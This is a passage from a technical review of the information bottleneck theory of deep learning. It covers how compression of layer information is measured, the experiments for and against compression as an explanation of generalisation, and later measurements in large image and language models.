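ϱ = (highest I(X;T) in any epoch − average over the last 50 epochs) / highest I(X;T).

If a layer's information peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6, its compression factor is 25%. Some compression occurred on every task, and a large majority of the experiments had a factor of at least 25%. In one MNIST network, which reached 96.8% accuracy, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. This suggests that its outputs had mostly collapsed into ten patterns, one for each digit.

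The compression factor doesn't measure when the information fell from its peak. In the plotted examples, the peak came in the first epoch. The MNIST network compressed within about a hundred of its 3,000 epochs, and a CIFAR-10 network lost input information faster than it gained label information. These results support compression during training, but not a long fitting phase followed by a longer compression phase.

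The factor also can't be negative, because an average never exceeds the maximum. Random fluctuations alone would make it slightly positive, so the frequency of values above 25% is more informative than the finding that every task showed some compression. Nothnagel and Geiger acknowledge that the factor can be positive even when information is rising at the end of training. This happened in a network trained on FashionMNIST, whose last hidden layer lost information and then regained it until it had as much as the layer before it.

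Lower final information went with higher accuracy in some designs and with lower accuracy in others.

### Dropout

Many ordinary networks already contain noise from dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting that randomly switches off some neurons at each training step. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved that with this standard form of dropout, the information a layer carries about a continuous input can still be infinite. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and each stays on with probability 0.8. All ten stay on about 11% of the time, and the layer then carries infinite information about the input. The average over all cases is therefore also infinite, and not knowing which neurons were on can reduce it by at most 10 bits.

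A continuous version of dropout does make the information finite under mild conditions. It multiplies each output by a random number close to 1, usually drawn from a bell curve. Because the noise is proportional to the output, shrinking all of a layer's outputs by the same factor does not count as compression. The same is true of adaptive bins.

Adilova and colleagues measured one layer in each of several networks with this kind of dropout. The networks included two trained on MNIST, with accuracies of 99% and 97%, and a version of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, that reached 94% on CIFAR-10. An estimator designed for this noise showed clear compression in all three, but binning showed none at any bin width they tried.

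This result reverses the usual criticism of binning, which is that it shows compression where no information has disappeared. The researchers suggested that the compression might not involve the kind of clustering that bins detect, or that they might have had too few samples for binning to work in such wide layers. They considered their results a strong indication that compression occurs, but not conclusive evidence for or against the bottleneck theory.

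### Reducing the data before measuring

In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the heavy sampling that wide layers require by first reducing the dimension of the data. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a small amount of continuous dropout after each layer. They used a second network to summarise each image in four numbers, reduced each layer's output to its four directions of greatest variation, and estimated the mutual information between the two summaries.

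They first tested the approach on artificial images of rectangles and blurred spots, whose mutual information they had set in advance. Their best estimator recovered it well. But in the MNIST network they found no clear large-scale compression phase. The information about the input rose and fell several times, and the number of these phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the loss, whereas in the 2017 experiment compression began after the network had fitted most of its training data.

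The summaries may have missed some of the information. Butakov and colleagues proved that shrinking the data can remove any amount of mutual information, even all of it. For example, if one number in a layer's output varies widely but is unrelated to the input, and another varies only slightly but depends strongly on the input, a summary that keeps only the direction of greatest variation discards the second number. The researchers cite estimates that MNIST images vary in about 12 or 13 independent ways, of which 3 to 10 capture the main features, so four numbers are near the lower end of that range. Their measurements describe the information that a layer's main directions of variation carry about an image's main features, and a layer could gain or lose finer details without changing the plots.

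### Low information without tight clusters

The clustering explanation works best when the noise has a fixed size. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested it in networks where the noise could vary with the input or scale with the output. They trained about 500 models with eight designs on five datasets, including text and images, and examined them at the end of training. Some models used continuous dropout. Others learned how much noise to add to each representation, under a loss that penalised information about the input beyond what the label provides.

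A simplified example explains why low information and tight clusters can occur separately. Suppose the outputs of one neuron vary within a class with variance s², and the noise has variance n². If both follow bell curves, the neuron's information about the input beyond its class is

½ log₂(1 + s²/n²).

With s² = n² = 0.01, the information is 0.5 bits. If training reduces s² to 0.0001, the clusters tighten and the information falls to about 0.007 bits. If training instead raises n² to 1, the information falls by the same amount, but the clusters of noiseless outputs stay as wide as before.

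In the trained models, low information did not reliably accompany tight clusters. The relationship was nonlinear and changed direction under some training settings. The researchers suspect that how well a model generalises affects both information and clustering, but they left this for later work.

These findings limit the clustering explanation without contradicting the earlier experiments. In Goldfeld and colleagues' networks, the noise level β stayed the same throughout training, so the network could lose information only by moving the representations, not by adding more noise.

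### From altered networks to ordinary ones

Butakov and colleagues treat noisy networks as proxies for ordinary ones, because small amounts of noise hardly change a layer's outputs. Lorenzen and colleagues object that noisy networks are qualitatively different from deterministic ones. For mutual information, this objection is stronger than the small change in outputs might suggest, because as the noise level β shrinks, the outputs approach those of the noiseless network, but with continuous inputs the information grows without limit, just as binned estimates do when the bins narrow. A noisy network's information plane therefore can't show how many bits the same network would hold without noise.

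Researchers who make noise part of the network must also choose its scale, β. Goldfeld and colleagues wanted to select β for the best performance, but sometimes used a higher value because the estimate takes too much computation when β is small. Performance limits how high β can be, since a network trained with too much noise makes more errors, as the MNIST results showed. It doesn't limit the choice of bin size, because binning never affects the network.

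Findings about clustering are easier to apply to ordinary networks, because researchers can measure distances between representations in those networks directly, as Goldfeld and colleagues did with MNIST. Results from quantised networks apply directly to the devices that run such networks. But the most reliable measurements of information come from layers of about ten neurons or fewer. In the more accurate 8-bit MNIST networks, almost no layer except the last lost enough information for an exact calculation to detect.

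## Tests of whether compression explains generalisation

Whether networks compress is a separate question from whether compression makes them generalise. The causal claim could mean that only networks that compress generalise, or that all networks that compress do. One counterexample would refute either version. The claim could also mean that more compression makes a network generalise better when nothing else changes. Testing that requires comparing many networks, or running an experiment that changes only compression.

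### Four combinations of compression and generalisation

Saxe and colleagues found examples of every combination:

| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses | Tanh network on the 2017 task | Tanh network trained on 30% of the 2017 patterns |
| Does not compress | ReLU network on the 2017 task, and a linear network | Linear network with 100 inputs and 100 examples |

The tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns overfitted modestly while their measured information about the input kept falling. This counts against the claim that compression prevents overfitting. It counts less against the theory that compression helps only when there is enough data, because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had themselves attributed the overfitting they saw with 5% of the patterns to compression.

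The linear networks give cleaner evidence because neither their test error nor their information has to be estimated. As in the experiment with irrelevant inputs, a linear "teacher" produces the answers and a linear "student" learns from them. Here the teacher also adds random noise to each answer:

Y = W₀X + ε,

where W₀ holds the teacher's weights and ε has variance σ². If W is the student's overall weights, all its layers multiplied together, and each input has variance 1, then the student's expected squared error on new data is

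E = ‖W₀ − W‖² + σ².

A hidden layer's information about the input is infinite, as in other deterministic networks, so Saxe and colleagues assumed that the layer's output has noise of variance 1. The information is then exactly ½ log₂ det(I + VVᵀ), where V is the matrix of weights from the input to that layer and I is the identity matrix.

Overfitting in such linear networks is worst when the number of examples equals the number of inputs, because a student with 100 weights can then match 100 answers exactly, including their noise. In a network with these equal numbers, the test error rose substantially during training and the hidden layer lost information about the label, but its information about the input did not fall. Another linear network generalised well, and its information about the input followed a similar path. The paper gives 100 inputs and 100 examples for both networks, which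 is probably a mistake for the one that generalised well, since the paper attributes the other's overfitting to the equal numbers.

The amount of information a hidden layer carries about the input can be unrelated to test error. Suppose a network multiplies its single input X by c in the hidden layer and then by 2/c in the output layer. Its output is 2X for any c, so its test error doesn't depend on c. But with the assumed noise, the hidden layer's information about X is ½ log₂(1 + c²), which is 0.007 bits for c = 0.1, 0.5 bits for c = 1 and 3.3 bits for c = 10. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks with this property.

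The four cases refute both universal claims, at least for compression as these methods measure it, but they don't rule out that compression helps on average. Geiger's review of 20 studies lists six that argue against a causal link, including those by Gabrié and colleagues and by Goldfeld and colleagues. Goldfeld and colleagues used orthonormal weights to remove compression without lowering accuracy. Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one.

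### Networks that cannot discard information

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested whether a network has to lose information by building one that can't. Each block of the network splits its input into two halves, x and y, and computes

x′ = y and y′ = x + F(y),

where F is a stack of ordinary layers. (The full design also rearranges the numbers, which is reversible too.) If x = 3, y = 5 and F(5) = 7, the output is (5, 10). To undo the step, one reads off y = 5, computes F(5) = 7 again and subtracts it from 10 to get x = 3. F itself can lose information, because nobody ever needs to invert it.

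The researchers trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Network | Error on ImageNet | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a standard image network | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, a partly reversible predecessor | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet with a widened input | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet of constant width | 26.7% | 29 million |

The wider i-RevNet matched the ResNet's accuracy but needed about seven times as many parameters. The narrower one made slightly more errors than networks of similar size, a gap that Jacobsen and colleagues thought further engineering could reduce. They could recover images from the narrower network's last convolutional layer with a relative error of about three parts in a million. The network averages over image positions and reduces the result to class scores only after that layer.

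The i-RevNet experiment refutes the claim that hidden layers must discard information for a network to generalise on a difficult task. Proofs had already shown that tanh networks with almost any weights preserve the input in principle, but the preserved differences between inputs can be too small to use. With the i-RevNet, the original image can be recovered in practice.

The experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues doesn't refute every form of the compression claim. They classified the outputs at each depth with two simple methods, one based on the nearest known example and the other on flat boundaries between classes. Both became more accurate with depth, as they did in a ResNet. Examples of the same class were therefore moving closer together, and different classes further apart, although the network had lost no information. The network also shrank most small changes to an image and kept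 a few large, so a measurement with added noise or wide bins might well have shown compression. The experiment also doesn't show whether discarding information would have helped.

### Correlations across many networks

If compression helps on average, networks with less information about their inputs should tend to be more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger checked this in their 375 binary networks. For each design and layer, they calculated the rank correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy on held-out data, both averaged over the last 50 epochs. A correlation of −1 would mean that networks with less information were always more accurate, and +1 would mean the reverse.

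| Task | Design | Correlation in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 patterns | Four narrow layers | +0.55 |
| MNIST | One wide layer, then narrow ones | −0.76 |
| MNIST | Narrow layers that shrink, then widen | +0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Layers that shrink to a bottleneck | +0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with different layer widths | +0.49 |

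Of the 19 reported correlations, 12 were significantly positive, four were significantly negative, and three were not statistically significant. On the 2017 task, where the theory began, more information in every layer was associated with higher accuracy.

The direction of the correlation also depended on weight decay, the penalty on large weights. In one CIFAR-10 design, accuracy rose and then fell as the penalty increased, so the choice of penalties could make the correlation positive or negative. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can have little information either because it has dropped irrelevant detail or because the network has learned too little for the layer to be informative about anything.

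In their 2026 study of about 500 models, Adilova and colleagues compared information and accuracy with how tightly the classes cluster. Their clustering score divides the spread within classes by the squared distance between class centres, so a low score means tight clusters.

In half of their setups, they trained networks with a loss that penalised I(X;T|Y), the information a layer keeps about the input beyond what the label provides, and varied the penalty's strength. Models with a weaker penalty kept more information, formed tighter clusters and were more accurate. The rank correlation between information and the clustering score was −0.83 on test data, so low information went with loose clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues had found the opposite in networks with fixed noise.

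Both results can be right, because a neuron's information beyond the class depends on the ratio of s², the variance of its noiseless outputs within the class, to n², the variance of the noise, while the visible width of the cluster depends on their sum:

| s² | n² | Information beyond the class | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 3.3 bits | 0.0101 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.007 bits | 0.0101 |
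| 0.01 | 1 | 0.007 bits | 1.01 |

The clusters in the top two rows are equally tight, yet one holds hundreds of times more information than the other. The clusters in the bottom two rows hold the same small amount of information, but noise spreads out the one in the last row. A network that can adjust its noise level, unlike one with fixed noise, can therefore lose information while its clusters loosen.

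The link was weaker in the other setups, which used continuous dropout and a loss term that encouraged or discouraged clustering. Its direction also changed between training settings, with a correlation of −0.54 for models that underfitted, 0.27 for models that trained normally and 0.37 for models that overfitted. Because of these reversals, Adilova and colleagues suspect that generalisation is a confounder that influences both information and clustering. If they are right, compression could correlate with accuracy even if neither compression nor clustering had improved the network.

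### What a generalisation bound can establish

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) make the strongest theoretical case for compression in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* They set out to repair an earlier conjecture that bounded the generalisation error by a quantity that grew with 2^I(X;T). The conjecture treated the layers up to T as fixed in advance, when they are actually fitted to the training examples.

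Low I(X;T) doesn't guarantee good generalisation by itself. Suppose a network memorises its training set, which is 205 of the 4,096 photographs from earlier, half of them cats. Its hidden layer outputs 1 for the training cats and 0 for every other photograph, including all new ones. The layer keeps only about 0.17 bits of information about the input, and the network makes no training errors. But it labels every new photograph a dog, so it is right only about half the time.

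Kawaguchi and colleagues added a term for what the layers have absorbed from the training set. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, they proved that with high probability

generalisation error ≤ √[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n],

where φ is the function computed by the layers up to T, S is the training set and n is the number of examples. I(φ;S) measures how much the learned layers reveal about the particular examples used in training. It is large for the memorising network, whose layers contain a list of its training cats. The result holds for every layer, so the layer with the smallest total gives the best limit.

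The number of examples needed also grows much more slowly with the bits a layer keeps than it did under the 2015 bound. That bound required about four million times as many examples for a layer that kept 12 bits as for one that kept 1 bit. The new bound makes the ratio about 12 if the layers are fixed in advance, so that I(φ;S) is zero.

The proof assumes independent examples, a loss with an upper limit, and finite numbers of possible inputs and layer functions, as on a digital computer. Where the information would be infinite, researchers can calculate it from binned layer outputs, but must then add a term to the bound for how much the binning could change the loss. Wider bins reduce the information but increase this term, so widening them can't improve the bound indefinitely.

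The theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training reduces either quantity and, like the 2015 bound, gives only an upper limit. Kawaguchi and colleagues call controlling the bottleneck one way to control generalisation error, but "not the only or necessary way". In an ordinary tanh network, the true I(X;T) stays at its maximum for almost all weights, so it can't explain why one such network generalises better than another.

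They also tested how well the two terms predict the gap between test and training loss. In 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 without a compression penalty, the lowest estimate of I(X;T|Y) in any layer correlated with the gap at 0.71. Adding the term for the training set raised the correlation to 0.85. By rank correlation, though, I(X;T) averaged over the layers did nearly as well alone (0.85) as the best combined measure (0.86). Deeper layers kept less information about the input, but the layers leading up to them held more information about the training set.

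These positive results don't contradict the mixed ones from binary networks, because one study predicted the gap between training and test loss and the other predicted accuracy. A network that has learned almost nothing has a small gap but poor accuracy. The information values for the CIFAR-10 networks were also calculated with noise added only for the analysis, so they partly reflect how close together the outputs were.

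Some training methods add a penalty that encourages compression. If the penalty improves performance, that is better evidence that compression can cause the improvement than a correlation would be. Adilova and colleagues cite uses of such penalties in learning from several views of the same object, learning several tasks at once, and making representations insensitive to irrelevant variation. But these methods usually add learned noise, which may itself reduce overfitting, and a strong enough penalty lowers accuracy, as it did in Adilova and colleagues' own experiments. The gains also don't show that networks trained without a penalty succeed because they compress.

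### Neural collapse and delayed generalisation

Neural collapse is an extreme form of geometric clustering. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reported it in networks that were kept in training after they had stopped making errors on the training data. In the last hidden layer, the outputs for each class converge towards a single point, the class mean. The class means move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from one another, so the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle. The weights of the final layer line up with these means, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

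Papyan and colleagues proposed that collapse improves generalisation. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that most of the evidence concerned training examples. When they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the training images collapsed but the test images did not. Collapse on training data isn't sufficient for generalisation, because one can construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training set and guesses at random on new inputs. It isn't necessary either, because networks that see each example at most once can generalise well without fitting a training set closely enough to collapse.

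Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connected collapse to the information plane through the variance within each class, measured on the whole data distribution and relative to the layer's largest output. Call this v. They added a little noise of variance σ² to the layer, for analysis only, and proved that

I(X;T|Y) ≤ v / 2σ² (in nats).

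They also proved a limit on classification errors that depends on v. For two classes, it is 1/(1 + m²/v), where m measures how far the class mean lies on the correct side of the boundary. With m = 0.5 and σ² = 0.01, reducing v from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers the limit on information from 18 bits to 0.7 bits and the limit on errors from 50% to about 4%. In this account, tighter classes lead to both compression and better generalisation, and the loss of information need not cause the improvement.

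The same analysis could explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Sakamoto and Sato proved that, under certain conditions, the time needed to fit the data doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, λ, while the time needed for the training classes to collapse grows as 1/λ, so weaker weight decay widens the gap between the two. The proof uses gradient descent without random batches, so the mechanism works without the noise that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby considered essential. However, it depends on weight decay, which their 2017 experiment didn't use, so it can't directly explain the original compression phase.

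In experiments on MNIST with unusually large starting weights, the network's representations of each class clustered more tightly when test accuracy improved, well after the network had fitted its training data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Estimates of the surplus information about the input also fell, although some were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. A separate measure of statistical dependence fell too.

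Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, however, found that the clusters in a small transformer learning modular arithmetic began to tighten while it was still memorising, before it could generalise. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that penalised tight, well-separated clusters. The penalty suppressed collapse but did not affect training or validation accuracy.

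Han and colleagues propose that flatness matters more. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly alter the training loss. They proved that neural collapse leads to flatness under standard assumptions, which would explain why collapse often accompanies good generalisation. When they pushed a network on CIFAR-10 away from flat solutions, validation accuracy stayed at about 60%, against a best of 78%, and it recovered when they stopped. The push also worked against the ordinary training loss, so the lack of flatness may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

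Collapse can even make a network less useful for tasks beyond its original one. Hui and colleagues found that networks with more collapse sometimes had worse features for a new task. If training maps all images of dogs to one point, for example, those features can't be used to tell breeds apart. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, makes the same argument about image completion and generation, which need details that a collapsed classifier has largely lost.

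## Compression measured in large image and language models

Most studies of large networks from 2025 and 2026 measure how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input, how many directions a layer's outputs vary in, or how much a blurred copy of the outputs reveals about a word. They do not estimate I(X;T) for the whole input. All three measures are finite, but one can show compression in a network where another does not.

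### Recovering a layer's input in image networks

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, examined nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They asked how much of a single layer's input one could reconstruct from its output. A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch at a time, so they sampled one patch per image instead of handling the whole layer. They fitted a linear decoder on 40,000 patches and scored it on 8,000 others:

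R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average patch every time scores 0.

Among layers whose filters span several pixels, the score fell from close to 1 to between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer.

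Depth was a less consistent predictor than what the researchers call effective compression. This is the number of directions that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Four ResNet50 layers of identical size show the difference:

| Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

Across the networks, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. Much of the loss occurs because a linear decoder can't rebuild 900 independent directions from 128 numbers.

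To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with the same layer given random weights, using the same patches. They also included four more networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In 10 of the 13 networks, the patches were on average harder to recover from trained layers than from random ones. The average change in score with training ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18. In four networks it was smaller than 0.01 in size, which the researchers consider too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder. The direction of the change also varied between layers of the same network. In SqueezeNet, training raised the score by 0.167 in layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in layers with larger filters.

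A small average change can hide larger effects that cancel out. The researchers copied properties of the trained weights onto random weights, one at a time. Copying the directions that the weights respond to raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying either how strongly the weights stretch each direction or how often each neuron is active lowered it in all 13. In ResNet50, copying these three properties changed recoverability by +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while training as a whole changed it by −0.003.

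The last layer of a VGG16 network scored 0.98 after training on ten classes and 0.75 after training on 100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two networks was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. The gap therefore came from the patches that reached each layer, not from the layer's own weights, so it is not evidence that the layers learned to discard more when trained on 100 classes. The patches came from a trained network even when the layer's weights were random, so the comparison does not show what a wholly untrained network would do.

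### What a limited decoder measures

R² is finite because it can't exceed 1, however much information the output holds. It belongs to a family of measures called V-information, which count only the information that a decoder from a specified set can extract.

A linear decoder's R² can differ greatly from Shannon's mutual information, as the single tanh neuron that Saxe and colleagues analysed shows. The neuron's output is tanh(wX), and the true information is infinite for every nonzero w, but the best linear decoder's R² is 0.93 at w = 1, 0.69 at w = 10 and 0.64 at w = 100. A decoder that could invert tanh would have an R² of 1 each time. Saturation thus lowers R² without any loss of information, just as it lowers estimates made with bins. Unlike an estimate from fixed bins, R² doesn't change when all the outputs shrink by the same factor, because the decoder can scale them up again.

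R² also gives more weight to inputs that vary more. Suppose a patch consists of two independent numbers with variances of 99 and 1. One layer passes on only the first number and another passes on only the second, each with the same small amount of noise relative to the number's variance. Both layers carry the same number of bits, but the first layer's R² is about 0.99 and the second's is about 0.01.

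Spiridonov and colleagues checked the score against exact information in small examples with added noise. Across encoders of tiny black-and-white patches, the score's rank correlation with exact information was 0.97 for the best possible decoder and 0.85 for the linear one. The linear decoder did worse when comparing encoders trained for a task with random ones, the comparison closest to their main experiment, and correctly identified which held more information in only 68% of pairs. In a second test, based on patch statistics from ResNet18, the trained filters of two layers carried fewer bits than random filters but allowed better reconstruction of the input when the noise was low. A difference in R² between trained and random layers is therefore weak evidence about how many bits training removed.

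### Compression during language-model pretraining

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns from a vast collection of text. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) drew information planes for this stage using checkpoints (saved copies) of the OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In their main plots, X is the current token and Y is the next one.

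Their estimator is a soft form of binning. It scales every representation to length 1, so that only its direction matters, compares it with 100 random reference directions, and turns the similarities into 100 weights that add up to 1. The estimate is the entropy of the average weights minus the average of the entropies computed for each token separately. This is the mutual information between the token and a reference direction drawn at random according to the weights, so it can't exceed log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The researchers average the estimate over layers and divide by this maximum. Among the finished models they compared, the highest value for single tokens was 0.15, or about 1 bit.

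In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, information about the current and next tokens first rose. As the loss levelled off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. When the researchers used sequences of three tokens instead of single ones, both fell together. The smallest model went through the initial rise but then oscillated without compressing much.

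Conklin and colleagues conclude that pretraining approaches optimal compression, but they did not compute the optimum for these models, because the calculation fails for large vocabularies. They used the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) instead, and acknowledge that the true curve can lie below it. For single tokens, the line isn't an upper bound either. A representation depends on all the preceding text, so it could use an earlier word to help predict the next token while containing no information about the current one. A model close to the line has similar estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y), but a better summary of the input could still exist.

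Across 47 finished models, the ratio of next-token to current-token information in a model's representations correlated at 0.52 with its average performance on six benchmarks. Models with less information about the current token also tended to perform better (−0.38), while information about the next token barely correlated with performance (0.08). Performance correlated more strongly with how much information the representations contained about which of two responses human raters had preferred (0.76). The models came from only six families, so they are not 47 independent cases.

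Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the spread of representations without reference to any particular token. They took the last layer's output at the end of each of 15,000 texts and computed an effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i. If 100 directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is 100. If one direction has 90% of it and the other 99 share the rest, the effective rank is about 2.2, although the outputs still vary in all 100 directions.

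In OLMo-2 models and in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the effective rank collapsed at the start of training, then expanded, and later contracted. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Accuracy on trivia questions rose mostly during the contraction.

Within each model, checkpoints with a lower effective rank tended to answer more science questions correctly, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. Any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate, and Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". They also found that Pythia-1B relies on directions with little variance, so a low effective rank doesn't mean that a model has discarded the information in them. Pythia-1B answered 83.8% of the science questions correctly, and 84.9% after the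 researchers removed the ten directions with the most variance. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about what guessing among four options would give.

They reproduced the three phases in a small linear model. The contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the model had nearly as many dimensions as classes, or when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error. The equations contain no gradient noise, so this explanation differs from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's.

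Later training could reverse the contraction. In an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on example answers and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. After the reinforcement learning, the model did better than before on a mathematics test when allowed 16 attempts per problem but worse when allowed 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

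Conklin and colleagues found that the representations of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model were still expanding late in pretraining, and suggested that the model was undertrained. Li and colleagues report a contraction in the same model. Both can be right, because they measure different things. Conklin and colleagues' measure averages over layers and tracks how well directions separate tokens, while Li and colleagues' measure tracks how evenly variance spreads in the last layer. Whether a model shows a compression phase therefore depends on the measure as well as the model.

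### The dip in the middle layers

Other researchers have looked for compression from layer to layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) applied a matrix-based entropy to all the token representations in a single text. This is a kernel measure of how many directions a set of vectors occupies. In Pythia models, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the final layers. The changes were much milder in BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each position, and in Mamba, which has a different architecture. Among five image models, only the one trained to predict the next patch of an image had the dip. The researchers attributed the dip to this kind of sequential prediction and called it an information bottleneck.

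The recovery means that name can't be taken literally. By the data processing inequality, once the middle layers lose information about the text, later layers cannot regain it.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a simpler cause. In the middle layers, the representation of the marker that opens the text becomes thousands of times larger. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the first token's representation has length 1,000 while the others have length 1. The first then supplies at least 99.99% of the total squared length. Even if the other 99 are as spread out as they can be, the entropy can't exceed about 0.002 bits, against a maximum of 6.6 bits. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, the first author of the 2017 study, is a co-author of both papers.

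The researchers proved a general version of this limit and then tested the cause. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed one component's contribution to the opening marker in the first layer. The marker stayed about as large as the other tokens, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models the marker grows in several stages, and the dip disappeared only when they removed all of those stages.

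Low entropy coincided with useful representations for some tasks. Skean and colleagues found that the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average across 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a similar peak in the middle layers, but next-token prediction kept improving up to the final layer. The benefit therefore depends on the task, and finding low entropy and better performance in the same layers doesn't show that low entropy causes the better performance.

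### Tests against the earlier objections

The dispute over small networks produced three tests for a measurement of compression: whether the quantity is finite and well defined, whether another estimator gives the same value, and whether the value differs in an untrained network.

| Study | Finite and well defined? | Another estimator? | Untrained baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiridonov and colleagues | Yes, relative to the decoder | Partly, with larger decoders | Yes, one layer at a time |
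| Conklin and colleagues | Yes, for the blurred outputs | Not tested | None reported |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, as a measure of spread | Not independently | None reported for language models |
| Skean and colleagues | Yes, as a measure of spread | Not tested for the entropy dip | Partly, from a checkpoint at step 1 |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Yes, as a measure of spread | Not independently | Partly, from checkpoints starting at step 1 |

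"Yes" in the first column applies to the quantity each group computed, not to I(X;T). Adilova and colleagues note that the matrix-based entropies only approximate the amount of information in a representation. The soft bins have a similar limitation. If no two texts produce exactly the same representation, one could in principle always read the current token from the representation. The true I(X;T) for tokens would then equal the token entropy throughout training, and the fall that Conklin and colleagues measured would be a change in geometry.

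Their robustness checks all used the same estimator. They still found the two phases when they halved the number of reference directions, used other texts or weighted every token equally. This rules out some accidental choices as the cause, but the phases could still be an effect of measuring by direction at one degree of blur. Li and colleagues varied the texts, their length and their number, and added a second measure, the rate at which variance declines from one direction to the next. This measure is calculated from the same list of variances as the effective rank, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence.

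The recoverability study gave its estimator a harder test. Replacing the linear decoder with the largest one left the sign of the difference between trained and random layers unchanged in 18 of 20 cases, but the scores were less stable. The researchers had required in advance that at least 80% of layers gain almost nothing from a larger decoder, and only 63% did. They therefore treat the scores as lower bounds.

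Early checkpoints indicate that the middle-layer dip is learned. In two Pythia models, the dip and the oversized marker appeared together at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Removing the marker's growth gives stronger evidence about the cause of the dip than a second estimator would have. It identifies the cause as one very long vector, rather than the network discarding irrelevant input.

No study in the table passes all three tests for a compression phase during training. The recoverability study comes closest on method, but it examined only networks that had finished training. Adilova and colleagues extended the proof that I(X;T) is finite under continuous dropout, which had covered ReLU networks, to smooth activation functions, including those common in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. This makes a better-defined measurement possible in principle, but they too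 measured their models only at the end of training.

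## How the dispute was conducted: code, peer review, press and citations

The first counterexample to the 2017 claims appeared within nine months, but an exact measurement took more than four years to appear. Much of the argument took place outside journals, in a recorded talk, a magazine article and an online discussion of the critics' paper.

### The Berlin talk and the press

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted their paper online in March 2017. It reached a much larger audience in August, when AI researchers shared a video of a talk Tishby had given in Berlin. On 21 September, Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* presented the theory to general readers, and Wired later reprinted the article on its website.

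Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had emailed Tishby after watching the talk. He called it "extremely interesting" and thought it might contain "the answer to a really major puzzle", but said he would have to listen to it another 10,000 times to really understand it. Alex Alemi of Google Research expected the bottleneck idea to be very important for future work. The physicist Kyle Cranmer said that, as a general principle of learning, it "somehow smells right". All three were commenting on the idea, without vouching for the measurements.

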